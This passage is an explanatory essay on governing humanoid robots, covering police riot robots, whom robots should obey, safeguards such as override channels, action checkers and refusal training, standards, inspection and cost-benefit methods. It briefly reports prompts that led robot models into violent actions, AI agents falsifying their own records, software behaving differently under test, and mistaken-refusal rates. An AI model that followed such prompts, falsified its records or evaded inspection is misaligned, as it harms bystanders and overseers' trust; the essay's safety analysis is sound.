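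The People's Armed Police, the Chinese force that handles riots, has imagined a riot squad made up entirely of machines, according to TechRadar. In its scenario, drones identify the protest's leaders, robots fence the crowd in, and nets and tasers bring the leaders down. The crowd, cut off from the internet, then goes home. A person still decides on each arrest, but remotely.

Some police uses of robots are mild. The Citizen's *China deploys robots to help police control traffic* describes a wheeled traffic robot in Hangzhou that spots e-bike riders without helmets and politely warns them, and that has no gun or power to arrest. Robots could also make some arrests safer, since a remote operator isn't in danger and can wait.

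The political worry is that robots won't refuse orders as human police sometimes have. Protests have sometimes succeeded because the police wouldn't attack people who reminded them of their own families. South China Morning Post's *Meet China's RoboCop* (2016) reported on an earlier police robot, AnBot, which Chinese military researchers were then developing. It quoted a human-rights observer who feared that the authorities would abuse a machine that carried out commands without question. An operator watching a screen can still refuse, but he is far from the crowd and his superiors can replace him within seconds.

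### Robots still need people, and institutions can adapt

A robot army needs technicians, electricity and spare parts, and today's machines often need one operator each. A ruler who replaced 10,000 riot police with 10,000 teleoperated humanoids would still need up to 10,000 people to control them. On this view, robots only shift the power to refuse orders from soldiers to the people who operate and maintain the machines.

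This objection is strong for now, but that depends on how many robots one person can handle. If an operator could supervise 20, the ruler would need only 500 operators, and it is easier to find 500 loyal people than 10,000. A technicians' strike would also take some months to cripple a robot police force, which might be too slow to stop a coup that lasts a weekend.

Foreign supply chains are another check. China makes the great majority of humanoids, so a ruler elsewhere who relied on them couldn't be sure of getting parts if Beijing disapproved of him. His own people could no longer veto his actions, but a foreign government could, which would do little to help them. The check is weakest in China, which makes its own humanoids.

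Institutions can adapt as well, and leaders often accept limits that nobody could force on them. Davidson and colleagues mention that George Washington and most later American presidents gave up power voluntarily after two terms. Rich countries responded to earlier waves of machinery with public schooling, pensions and limits on working hours. But these reforms took decades, and workers won many of them through strikes, which robots would make less effective.

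The disagreement is therefore largely about speed. *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications* (2026), from the state website China.org.cn, cites an industry report that puts China's humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 40,000. That is nearly twice Counterpoint's worldwide count for the same months, but even the higher figure is tiny compared with the number of people in work, so governments have some time to respond. They have less time in offices, where software can replace people without any machines having to be built.

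### Whom should a robot obey?

Most of the dangers in this argument come from robots that do as they are told, so better obedience can't remove them. Each simple rule about whom to obey fails in a different way:

| The robot | In a flat | At a protest |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys anyone | Opens the door for a burglar | Attacks whomever a stranger points at |
| Obeys only its owner | Locks an old woman in because her grandson owns it | Beats peaceful marchers for the ministry that owns it |
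| Refuses unlawful orders | Withholds strong painkillers because it wrongly suspects a crime | Clears the square after the government bans protests |

A robot that obeys anyone is the easiest kind to reject, but the right prompts can make a more careful robot behave the same way. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which such prompts could have led robots to detonate explosives or deliberately collide with people.

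Most buyers would expect a robot to obey only its owner, and in a household this prevents a good deal of harm. Such obedience becomes dangerous as the owner becomes more powerful. A ministry that owned a million obedient robots would have an army, whereas power would be spread widely if each robot had a different owner.

Teaching robots to refuse unlawful orders seems the best of the three, but a robot has to know what the law is. Davidson and colleagues ask what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when a court and a president each claim the law is on their side. They add that AI systems usually know less about the situation than people do and are easier to fool. A president could tell the robots that the court's ruling was a forgery. The law can also permit terrible things, and a ruler with a majority in parliament can change it.

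Mistaken refusals would also create pressure to weaken the rule. Suppose police robots receive a million orders a year, of which 100 are unlawful. If they refuse 99% of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuse 1% of the others, they will make 99 correct refusals and 9,999 mistaken ones. Only about one refusal in a hundred would be right, and police chiefs would soon ask the manufacturer for a way to override them. Someone planning a coup would want the same override. Robots that refused only flagrantly unlawful orders, such as an order to fire on unarmed people, would wrongly refuse fewer orders and so give the police less reason to demand an override.

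What a robot does after it refuses an order also matters. A soldier who puts down his rifle withdraws his help, whereas one who arrests the president takes power himself. If developers build robots that use force against leaders they judge to be acting illegally, a mistaken judgement, or a false message that all the robots accept, could start the coup the rule was meant to prevent. A robot that stands still when it refuses is much safer, though it won't protect the marchers from anyone else.

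## Which safeguards could reduce the danger and keep the benefits?

Vermeer and colleagues arrange safeguards for robots in a pyramid with three layers. The base is safe design, such as putting a stop button on a care robot. The middle is security against tampering and hacking, such as encrypting the robot's radio. The top is law and incentives, such as making the manufacturer pay for injuries. They also list nine example policies for mobile robots and warn that putting any of them into practice would involve trade-offs.

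The nine safeguards target accidents, misalignment, misuse and takeover, and most of them make the robot somewhat less useful. Even together, they would do little about structural risk, because a robot that meets every rule can still put a care agency out of business.

### Safe design

A limit on speed or force makes a robot less dangerous no matter who gives it orders, so it helps against all four routes to harm. The limit is only reliable if it is built into the hardware, for example by using a small motor, because anyone who can update the robot's software can raise a limit set there.

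The main drawback of speed and force limits is that tasks take longer. A robot moving at 0.25 metres per second takes 40 seconds to travel 10 metres, compared with 5 seconds at 2 metres per second. The delay hardly matters for a cup of tea but could matter for an inhaler. Force limits also protect people least in care work, because a robot strong enough to lift a man is strong enough to hold him down.

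Some robots instead stop when a person comes too close. Suppose a humanoid walking at 1 metre per second needs one second to come to a stable halt, and a person is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot slows down evenly, the gap between them shrinks by

1.6 × 1 + ½ × 1 × 1 = 2.1 metres

before it stops. It therefore has to start braking when the person is more than 2 metres away, and no robot can dress somebody from that distance. Tech Briefs quotes a similar objection, that a humanoid's main value is in touching things, which a rule against contact prevents.

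The principle of least functionality goes further than a speed limit because it leaves out capabilities that a robot doesn't need. Vermeer and colleagues propose that designers choose only the sensors, joints, hands and computing power that a task needs, and justify anything more. For example, a robot that only carries laundry would have no microphone, and one that only patrols corridors would have no hands. This reduces the harm that a fault, a bad order or a hacker could cause, but it also removes much of the reason to buy a general-purpose robot.

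Building robots with only the abilities their jobs require could also fail in practice, because making one design is cheaper than making ten. A manufacturer might sell the same humanoid to everyone and switch off the unneeded abilities in software. An update or a hacker could switch them on again, which is much easier than adding a hand that the robot was built without.

Leaving out a powerful onboard computer makes a robot less useful to an attacker, but a robot that needs a large model must then reach it over a network. Attackers can target that connection, and the robot may stop working when the connection fails, as Baidu's taxis did in Wuhan.

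Safe shutdown mainly limits the harm from accidents. Vermeer and colleagues propose an order of priorities for a malfunctioning robot: avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go somewhere safe and wait for repair. A wheeled robot could roll into a corner, but a walking humanoid would have to lower itself safely before shutting down. The main drawback is false alarms, since a robot that shuts down too readily could leave someone stranded on the toilet.

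They also want people to monitor hazardous operations at the crucial points. In a care home, a carer might watch each time the robot lifts a resident. The robot would still spare her back, but it would save her little time.

### Security, and who gets the override

One of the nine policies would let robots install updates only when they are at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would make it harder to hijack a robot with a fake update and prevent a faulty update from taking effect while the robot is lifting something. It would be a small inconvenience for robots that recharge every day, but robots with swappable batteries might seldom visit a charging station, so their owners would have to bring them in for updates.

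The cable doesn't protect against a harmful update from the manufacturer's own servers, whether a hacker or a government is behind it. Manufacturers could limit the damage by updating a few robots first. If a company with a million robots updated 1% of them and waited a week before updating the rest, a bad update would reach 10,000 robots before anyone had a chance to notice. But the other 990,000 would wait a week longer for any repair the update contained, and an attacker could get around the delay by writing an update that did nothing harmful until a chosen date.

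Another policy would ban robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised controllers. This would prevent many attacks that begin within radio range. It would also stop a daughter from checking on her father through his robot unless she counted as an authorised controller. A robot that relied on an AI model in a data centre couldn't work at all.

For the exception for authorised controllers, Vermeer and colleagues want robots to have an encrypted channel through which a person can direct them, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots. An operator could use it to steer a malfunctioning robot away from a staircase or regain control of a hijacked one. But attackers would want access to this channel most of all, because it overrides the robot's other instructions.

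Whether the channel is worth having depends on how likely such a theft is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it prevents 100 injuries a year in a fleet of a million robots, and that a thief who gained control of it could injure 100,000 people. The two balance when the yearly chance of a theft is

100 / 100,000 = 0.1%

If the chance is higher than that, the safeguard injures more people than it protects. Nobody knows the real figure, and the security record of today's robots isn't encouraging.

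Giving each robot its own key would help, although the manufacturer would have to protect its store of keys very well. Restricting what the channel can do would probably help more. If the channel could only make a robot put down its load, sit and stay still, someone who stole the keys could leave many people without help but couldn't use the robots to attack them. The operator would also lose the ability to steer the robot, which seems a good trade-off in a flat but a worse one beside an oil tank.

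Radio transmitters around a site such as a refinery could broadcast a keep-out signal, and every mobile robot would carry a receiver that made it stay away. The main benefit would be preventing accidents, but the signal could also stop an owner from sending an unmodified robot somewhere dangerous. A hijacker who had rewritten the robot's software could make it ignore the signal, unless the receiver could stop the robot independently of that software. A fake transmitter could also keep a care robot out of its patient's bedroom.

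Location beacons would broadcast where robots are and whether they are working properly. This would help people find malfunctioning robots and trace misuse to an owner. The United States already requires drones to broadcast their identity and location, according to Perlo and colleagues. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a Chinese draft plan for humanoid standards proposes a unique identifier for each robot. But a hijacked robot could falsely signal that it is working properly. Burglars could also use beacons to find flats with a care robot, and therefore probably a frail resident.

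These measures have been studied less than collisions and falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most focused on physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity or standards.

### Refusals, written rules and checks on actions

None of these security measures would stop the grandson who orders the robot to tip the soup. RAND's pyramid barely covers harmful orders from authorised people, so it has to be supplemented with measures that shape the robot's values.

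The most direct protection against misuse is to train a model to refuse harmful orders. This also helps if a stranger has taken control of the robot's instructions but not its software. The drawback is mistaken refusals, such as when a kitchen robot won't hand a cook a knife. Refusals don't appear reliable enough to depend on alone, since Azeem, Hundt and colleagues found that models accepted violent instructions. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker might also arrange a scene in front of a robot's cameras to make the model produce a dangerous action, an attack that defences designed only for text or only for images might miss.

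A written robot constitution, like those Sermanet and colleagues tested, makes a robot only slightly less useful if its rules are good. But a high benchmark score is limited evidence of reliability, because judging a described situation correctly is easier than acting well in a real kitchen.

A separate program can also check each action before the motors carry it out. Roboticists have long had mathematical methods for this, and Perlo and colleagues mention control barrier functions among them. A simple version for keeping a robot away from a person is

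approach speed ≤ k × (distance − safe distance)

If k is 1 per second and the safe distance is 0.5 metres, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second from 2.5 metres away and at 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away, and it must stop approaching at 0.5 metres. The robot can't cross the boundary as long as the person stands still, the robot measures the distance correctly and it can slow down fast enough. Under those conditions, this is a much stronger guarantee than any trained refusal, but it only covers distance. It doesn't prevent a robot from pouring bleach into a glass, and a robot that washes people needs a rule based on force instead.

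A second AI model could look for mistakes like the bleach. The robot in the earlier example, which faced 200 safety-relevant choices a day, made a mistake every five days on average. If the checker catches 95% of the mistakes, one gets through every

5 / 0.05 = 100 days

If the checker also blocks 1% of good actions, it will interrupt the robot's work about twice a day. The calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated errors. If both rely on the same blurred label, the checker may approve the other model's mistake.

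These figures are illustrative, because there are few good tests for embodied AI and hardly any evidence from homes. Until there is more evidence, it seems unwise to give a robot a dangerous physical ability and rely on its model to refuse to misuse it.

### A ban on general AI in robots

The most far-reaching of the nine policies would keep artificial general intelligence out of the software that controls robots. Robots would use narrow AI made for navigation and particular tasks. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that a general AI could still help produce this narrow software. But a related policy would forbid it from building or downloading robot controllers unless a person directly authorises and supervises the work.

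The ban aims to prevent a misaligned AI, or an attacker with a very capable one, from acting through robot bodies. It would sacrifice no benefits today, since no AI meets the paper's definition of general intelligence, but it could sacrifice large ones later. For example, narrow software might steer a robot around a fallen chair, but it might not detect that a patient hasn't touched his lunch.

The limits of the ban would also be hard to define. Vision-language-action models already handle a range of jobs, and no obvious line separates a very versatile model from a general one. A narrow robot that takes spoken orders would obey a general AI speaking through a phone, unless it could tell that the speaker wasn't a person. Someone who has to approve software written by a general AI may not understand it well enough to find a hidden fault.

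Vermeer and colleagues propose a narrower ban on producing and selling armed, generally capable robots with such AI in every civilian setting. This ban seems easier to defend because civilians would lose very little and an inspector can at least see a gun.

### Matching the rules to the robot and the place

A robot vacuum is fairly harmless in a living room, but it could carry a microphone into a general's office. Vermeer and colleagues therefore argue that restrictions should usually depend on both what a robot can do and where it works. In each place, more capable robots would face stricter rules. They would allow specialised robots in most homes and offices with few rules, add rules for work near vulnerable people or on military bases, and ban even simple robots from the most critical sites.

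They don't work through a humanoid in detail, but the principle gives fairly clear answers for the same machine in three places:

| Setting | Main concerns | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with trained staff | Falls, collisions, takeover of a whole fleet | Full strength and speed where people stay out; updates by cable; a tested shutdown |
| Care home | Injury to frail people, spying, abuse by someone with access | Low speed, no unnecessary sensors, approval for each added task, a carer present for lifts |
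| Military command centre | Espionage and sabotage | Not allowed in |

In the command centre, the robot might save a few hours of fetching and cleaning, but a single recorded conversation could be a disaster. The care home is the hardest case because the benefit and the danger are both large. A ban there would withhold help from the people who need it most, who are also the least able to move out of the robot's way.

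The approach depends on the robot staying in its intended setting. A warehouse could sell its old humanoids to a care home, where they would be as strong as before. Perlo and colleagues suggest that the law could confine a robot to the settings its maker designed it for, perhaps with the help of remote identification. This is one of the better uses for a beacon, although in a private home a beacon would raise the privacy problem described above.

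### Certification, recorders and liability

Perlo and colleagues want governments to require that embodied AI systems pass safety evaluations before the public can use them. Each system would come with a "model card" describing its training data, test results, suitable settings and safety measures. Requirements would rise with the risk, so a toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine. Governments would also have to decide who does the testing, since laboratories that now check materials and locks can't be expected to evaluate a robot's judgement.

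Certification would mainly catch accidents and misjudgements, and its cost depends on how much evidence the examiner wants. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, an examiner can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. To show that a robot drops fewer than one patient in 100,000 lifts, a manufacturer would need

3 / (1/100,000) = 300,000 lifts without a drop

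With 100 robots each lifting a dummy ten times an hour, this takes 300 hours, or about twelve and a half days without a break. That is feasible for one version of the software, but if every update required a new test, manufacturers would delay repairs or avoid improvements. The test also doesn't show how the robot would handle a person who panics or grabs its arm, or what it would do under an attacker's control.

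An incident recorder, like an aircraft's black box, would keep the robot's sensor data and if possible its reasoning from the minutes before an accident. The recording could show who was to blame and help prevent later accidents. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that it would also give hackers more data to steal. Overwriting the recording every few minutes unless something goes wrong would reduce that risk, but could erase the evidence of an injury that nobody notices for hours. The robot's AI also shouldn't be able to edit the recording, since OpenAI's agents sometimes falsified theirs.

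Perlo and colleagues consider the European Union's guidance on how long to keep such data contradictory, because one law specifies a year and another at least six months. A manufacturer that keeps the data for a year satisfies both, so the conflict may be smaller than it seems.

Liability works by making somebody pay for the harm. Suppose a better wrist brake costs $60 a robot and would prevent one $1 million injury for every 10,000 robots. The expected saving is

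$1,000,000 / 10,000 = $100 a robot

A manufacturer that has to pay for every injury will fit the brake. But if only one victim in three can prove the manufacturer was at fault, the amount it can expect to save by fitting the brake falls to about $33, which gives it a financial reason to leave the brake out.

When a robot injures someone, fault could be difficult to prove because the owner's last instruction, a software company's model or the original maker's hardware may have contributed. Perlo and colleagues recommend naming a responsible party in advance, as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act does with its "authorised self-driving entity". They also warn that strict product liability could deter manufacturers from making useful robots, which would be a loss in elder care.

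Liability is least effective at preventing the largest disasters. If one shared flaw caused 100,000 injuries at $1 million each, the $100 billion in damages would bankrupt most robot makers. A company has no extra financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it could pay. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because the insurer would want to inspect the robots, but preventing a mass failure probably requires rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

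### The state of the technical standards

Laws often leave engineering details to technical standards, many of which come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. As of September 2026, no ISO standard fully covered walking humanoids. According to a guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), none of the five ISO texts it examined on humanoid and legged robots had been published yet.

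The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety and a test for the maximum force of some robot arms, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. But the standard's published scope excludes military, police, healthcare and consumer robots. It also doesn't address the risks of a robot moving about, according to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, so it suits a warehouse humanoid's arm movements better than its walking.

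Its legal position in Europe is also unsettled. The Robot Report's *Are suppliers ready for new robot safety standards?* (2026) reports that the EU had not listed the new edition in its Official Journal by the middle of the year. The article says listing will make the standard mandatory, but EU law normally treats a listed standard as one accepted way to show that a machine complies and lets manufacturers use others. The article also found that large suppliers were mostly ready for the change, while newer ones, particularly from China, were not. That matters for humanoids because Chinese firms make most of them.

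ISO 13482 covers service robots, so it is the closest fit for a care home. The 2014 edition was still in force when ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed its replacement as a final draft awaiting approval. The draft covers physical contact between robots and people, but Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, objects that it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). If he is right, two manufacturers could follow the same standard and sell robots that grip a patient's arm with very different force.

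The main gap in current robot standards is balance. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, note that most of these standards assume a machine that stays upright by itself, while the average humanoid weighs 66 kg and can fall on a toddler. They add that holding a person, for example to help them out of bed, goes beyond the existing standard for robots that work alongside people.

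ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill part of this gap. It covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that may become unstable without power. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes it as a committee draft, a fairly early stage. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't cover a flat or most of a care home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, although a remotely steered humanoid can fall just as hard.

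The project has a target date of about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, which reports on a talk by a leader of standards work in the United States. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. The speaker called the three-year schedule fast, but even at the early 2026 shipment rate, manufacturers would ship about 80,000 more humanoids before the standard appeared.

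Manufacturers play a large part in writing the safety standard for humanoids. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says the company helps lead the work, and Boston Dynamics also helps lead the American delegation. Manufacturers know more than anyone about how humanoids fall, but they also have a reason to prefer requirements that their own robots already meet, so the process would benefit from more carers and accident investigators.

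### Catching robots that break the rules

Rules about robots work only as well as they can be checked. Vermeer and colleagues say that rogue builders may ignore a ban on risky capabilities, and that legitimate companies may meet its strict definition while defeating its purpose. If a law allowed software updates only by cable, for example, a company could send new "settings" by radio that changed the robot's behaviour just as much.

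Random inspections would catch some offenders. If a share f of robots breaks a rule and inspectors test n of them, the chance of finding at least one offender is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose inspectors test 300 robots from a fleet of a million. If 1% of the fleet breaks the rule, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 100 robots break it, the chance is about 3%. Inspection therefore works quite well against a manufacturer that cheats on its whole production line, but badly against a small group that modifies a few robots for an attack.

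The calculation also assumes that an inspector can recognise an offending robot. That is realistic for hardware, because she can measure how hard an arm pushes. Software is more difficult to inspect, because it can change the next day and can behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions check.

Regulators should put the most important limits where somebody can measure them. A care robot with weak motors is easier to check than one with strong motors that software holds back. But a robot that lifts people needs strong motors, so its regulator would have to inspect the software too, and keep inspecting it for as long as the manufacturer could send updates.

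## How can a policymaker weigh the benefits against the risks?

A government can allow humanoids freely, allow them with safeguards such as cable-only updates and tested shutdowns, or ban them. People have proposed several methods for making such choices, and different methods can lead to opposite decisions about the same robot.

### Adding up the expected value

The most explicit method multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. The numbers in this example are invented. Humanoids bring a country benefits of $50 billion a year, but each year there is a chance p of a catastrophe, such as a mass takeover, that costs $2 trillion. Safeguards cost $5 billion a year and halve p. A ban forgoes all the benefits and removes the risk. In billions of dollars a year, the options are worth

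free use = 50 − 2,000p

safeguards = 50 − 5 − 1,000p

ban = 0

Safeguards are better than free use when the $1,000p billion they save is more than the $5 billion they cost, which is when p is above 0.5%. A ban is better than safeguards when $1,000p billion is more than the remaining $45 billion, which is when p is above 4.5%. Safeguards are the best choice when p is between 0.5% and 4.5%.

The answer changes a great deal if the safeguards work badly. If they cut the risk by only a tenth, they are worth 45 − 1,800p.

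| Yearly chance p | Free use | Safeguards that halve the risk | Safeguards that cut it by a tenth | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48 | 44 | 43.2 | 0 |
| 1% | 30 | 35 | 27 | 0 |
| 3% | −10 | 15 | −9 | 0 |
| 6% | −70 | −15 | −63 | 0 |

The weaker safeguards are never the best choice, because free use is better when p is below 2.5% and a ban is better when p is above that. They remove a tenth of the risk but also a tenth of the benefits, which is no better than having a tenth fewer robots. A safeguard is worth having only if it removes a larger share of the risk than of the benefits.

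The $2 trillion could represent deaths as well as damage. US agencies generally value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), so $2 trillion corresponds to 200,000 deaths. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the same value to the much larger danger of a catastrophe from advanced AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head, or $5,000 a year over twenty years. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year on prevention could be justified if the spending is effective enough.

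Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even for governments that give no special weight to the distant future. Their argument concerns AI in general, and nobody knows how much humanoids add to that risk. But it does show that a fairly small probability of catastrophe can justify expensive precautions.

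Unfortunately, nobody knows p, and a few years without a catastrophe reveal little about it. To be 95% confident from experience alone that p was below 0.5%, a government would need about

3 / 0.005 = 600 years

without one, and the robots and the attackers would have to stay the same throughout. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a similar problem with nuclear power. Severe accidents are so rare that most people who run the plants never experience one, and the plants are too complex for anyone to calculate the risk reliably.

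An official could therefore pick a value of p that gives the answer she already wanted. The calculation is still useful because it shows what each side has to believe. If the safeguards would halve the risk, someone who opposes them must think p is below 0.5%, and someone who wants a ban must think it is above 4.5%.

### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before the evidence of harm is complete. Under the weak version that governments agreed to in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version would let a government require cable-only updates for robots before anyone had hijacked a fleet.

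A strong version of the precautionary principle prohibits any activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk. It would keep humanoids off the market until their makers had shown that a mass takeover was practically impossible.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) accepts the weak version of the principle and rejects the strong one. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so the strong version, taken literally, forbids both humanoid robots and a ban on them. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from people who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. A ban on humanoids could likewise leave a frail man on the floor with nobody to help him up.

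Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They worry more about dangers that come to mind easily, and they dislike losing what they have more than missing out on a benefit they never had. For example, a humanoid killing its owner would be widely reported, while few newspapers would report a death that a humanoid could have prevented.

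Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong version neither demands zero risk nor ignores trade-offs. He says it shifts the burden of proof, so that companies have to study the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. This is a good defence for dangers that a company can test, for example by having its robots lift dummies 300,000 times. But a manufacturer can't prove by testing that nobody will ever hijack its whole fleet, so for that danger the burden of proof would amount to a ban unless the regulator said what lesser evidence would be enough.

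Sunstein's more practical suggestion is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. By that standard, the danger of a full-sized humanoid falling on someone already justifies controls, since the physics is well understood. The published break-ins probably justify security rules too. The risk of a coordinated robot uprising, which depends on AI that doesn't exist yet, mostly justifies research for now.

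Governments don't always apply the precautionary principle honestly. The OECD notes that in energy policy they have sometimes invoked it because of political pressure and existing fears, without properly evaluating the risk. Sunstein mentions European farmers who appealed to precaution to keep out American competitors. A country with a struggling robot industry would have a similar reason to declare foreign humanoids dangerous.

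### Act now or wait?

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Humanoids are still at the early stage because few are in use.

The dilemma is less severe for some dangers than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators have done fairly well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. The danger of a humanoid falling on a toddler is familiar from other heavy objects, so a regulator needn't wait for injuries before setting limits.

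The article also counts nuclear power and civil aviation as successes, even though their worst risks are hard to calculate. Both industries have a limited number of sites or standard designs, skilled operators, several layers of protection, and broad agreement that safety rules should be strict. A million robots in private homes would have few of these advantages. But a few companies run the servers that update the robots, and a government could regulate those servers almost as strictly as nuclear power stations.

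Harms that depend on how people respond are much harder to foresee. For example, nobody can test in a laboratory whether families will visit a relative less often once a robot does the lifting.

RAND argues for acting now partly because changing designs early costs little. Vermeer and colleagues also want governments to set up permanent institutions for robot safety, as the United States did for aviation, and warn that it will probably be too late once the technology has arrived. They find few, if any, comprehensive "no regrets" options, meaning restrictions that would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small. Banning robots that have both legs and skilled hands would be safer, but it would remove most of what makes humanoids useful.

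Yet the same paper claims that policymakers probably won't regret acting early. The two claims fit together if early action mainly means preparing to regulate, by training inspectors and collecting accident reports. In the invented example, an inspectorate that cost $100 million a year and cut the risk by a twentieth would be worth having once p exceeded

0.1 / (0.05 × 2,000) = 0.1%

If the danger turned out to be imaginary, the government would have wasted $100 million a year, far less than the $50 billion a year an unnecessary ban would cost.

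The case for waiting to regulate is that early rules may address the wrong danger. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* argues that faster adoption can even be better if regulators learn about harms mainly by seeing a technology in use, because the harms come to light sooner. The argument is stronger when society can reverse adoption.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) supports a more cautious approach. In its model, it is best to adopt a new technology slowly at first and speed up as society learns about the risks. If the potential damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly.

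The disagreement is largely about how people learn, and trials offer a compromise. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that the regulator first decide whether to release a system at once or test it in a restricted setting. After a test, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

The example shows how valuable a trial could be. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 5%, so a government that had to choose immediately should ban humanoids and get nothing. If a trial could reveal the true figure, the government would allow free use at 0.1%, worth $48 billion a year, and ban the robots at 10%. The information would therefore be worth $24 billion a year, the average of $48 billion and zero.

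A real trial of a thousand robots in care homes would show how often they drop people, but it would reveal little about the chance of a disaster involving a million robots, because it would be too small to cause one. The trial would also be hard to reverse if the homes dismissed their carers when the robots arrived, so it would be wise to keep the carers until it ends.

### "If we don't build them, someone else will"

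A government that stops its companies from making humanoids may just shift the orders to a rival country. It would then lose the industry and might still find the robots in its own shops or in a foreign army. Vermeer and colleagues, who worry about Chinese dominance of robotics, suggest that the United States consider measures to defend its manufacturers as well as regulate them.

A simple test shows when restraint by one country would make the world more dangerous. It would do so if

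share of the lost production that rivals replace × danger of a rival's robot relative to a domestic one > 1

If a country makes 100,000 fewer robots and its rivals make 80,000 more, the world has 20,000 fewer robots. The rivals' extra robots pose a fifth less danger in total than the ones they replace if each is equally dangerous, but 60% more if each is twice as dangerous. Anyone who uses the competition argument should therefore have some evidence of how many more robots rivals would make and how dangerous those robots would be by comparison. A country may also fear for its own position even if the world becomes safer, and that fear is most reasonable for military robots.

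The argument is weaker against rules on how people may use robots. If a country limits the arm speed of every robot in its care homes, the limit applies to imports too, so foreign makers gain no advantage there. Vermeer and colleagues suggest requiring foreign companies to meet the same standards before they can sell in the United States. Domestic makers might still lose some sales abroad if the safer robots cost more.

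Past attempts to restrict technologies have had mixed results. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes how US export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s because software crosses borders easily. After Congress restricted federal funding for research on human embryos in 1996, private companies and some states paid for it instead. But in the same decade, countries agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and interest in such weapons still seems low.

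Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand. Humanoids are somewhere in between, because a robot factory is hard to hide, but anyone can copy the software, and demand could become very strong. None of the bans he examined was fully effective, but a ban that some people evade can still prevent a good deal of harm.

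People can use the competition argument to justify anything if they don't say which restriction would fail and why. A company could use it to defend a robot with or without a stop button, and so could its foreign rival. If both countries would be safer under a shared limit, competition is a reason to negotiate one. The hard part is checking that the other country complies, especially with limits on software.

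### Developing protection first

Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce risks and, where possible, slowing down those that increase them. It has one large advantage over restraint, which is that it doesn't need everyone to agree. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous robot is safe to sell. The chance that at least one of them sells it is

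1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

But if ten funders each have a 10% chance of paying for a useful safety device, there is the same 65% chance that somebody develops it. Sandberg makes the general point that one sensible funder can be enough to help prevent harm, just as one mistaken actor can be enough to cause it.

He distinguishes safety, defensive and substitute technologies. For a care robot, a safety technology might be a routine that lowers the machine gently when a motor fails. A defensive technology, such as a bedroom lock that robots can't open, would protect people without changing the robot. A substitute would do the job with less risk, as a ceiling hoist does for some patients.

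The protection also has to be ready early enough for people to build it in. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks and were slow to adopt them, and that the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros. A robot maker that adds a safety device to a finished product could meet similar resistance from its engineers and customers.

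The main difficulty is that many protective technologies are themselves dual-use in the broad sense, and some are in the military sense too. Software that detects people so a robot can avoid them could also help it chase them. Fingertip sensors could stop a robot from bruising a patient, but they could also help it hold a rifle. The US Army has already awarded a prize for a set of such sensors.

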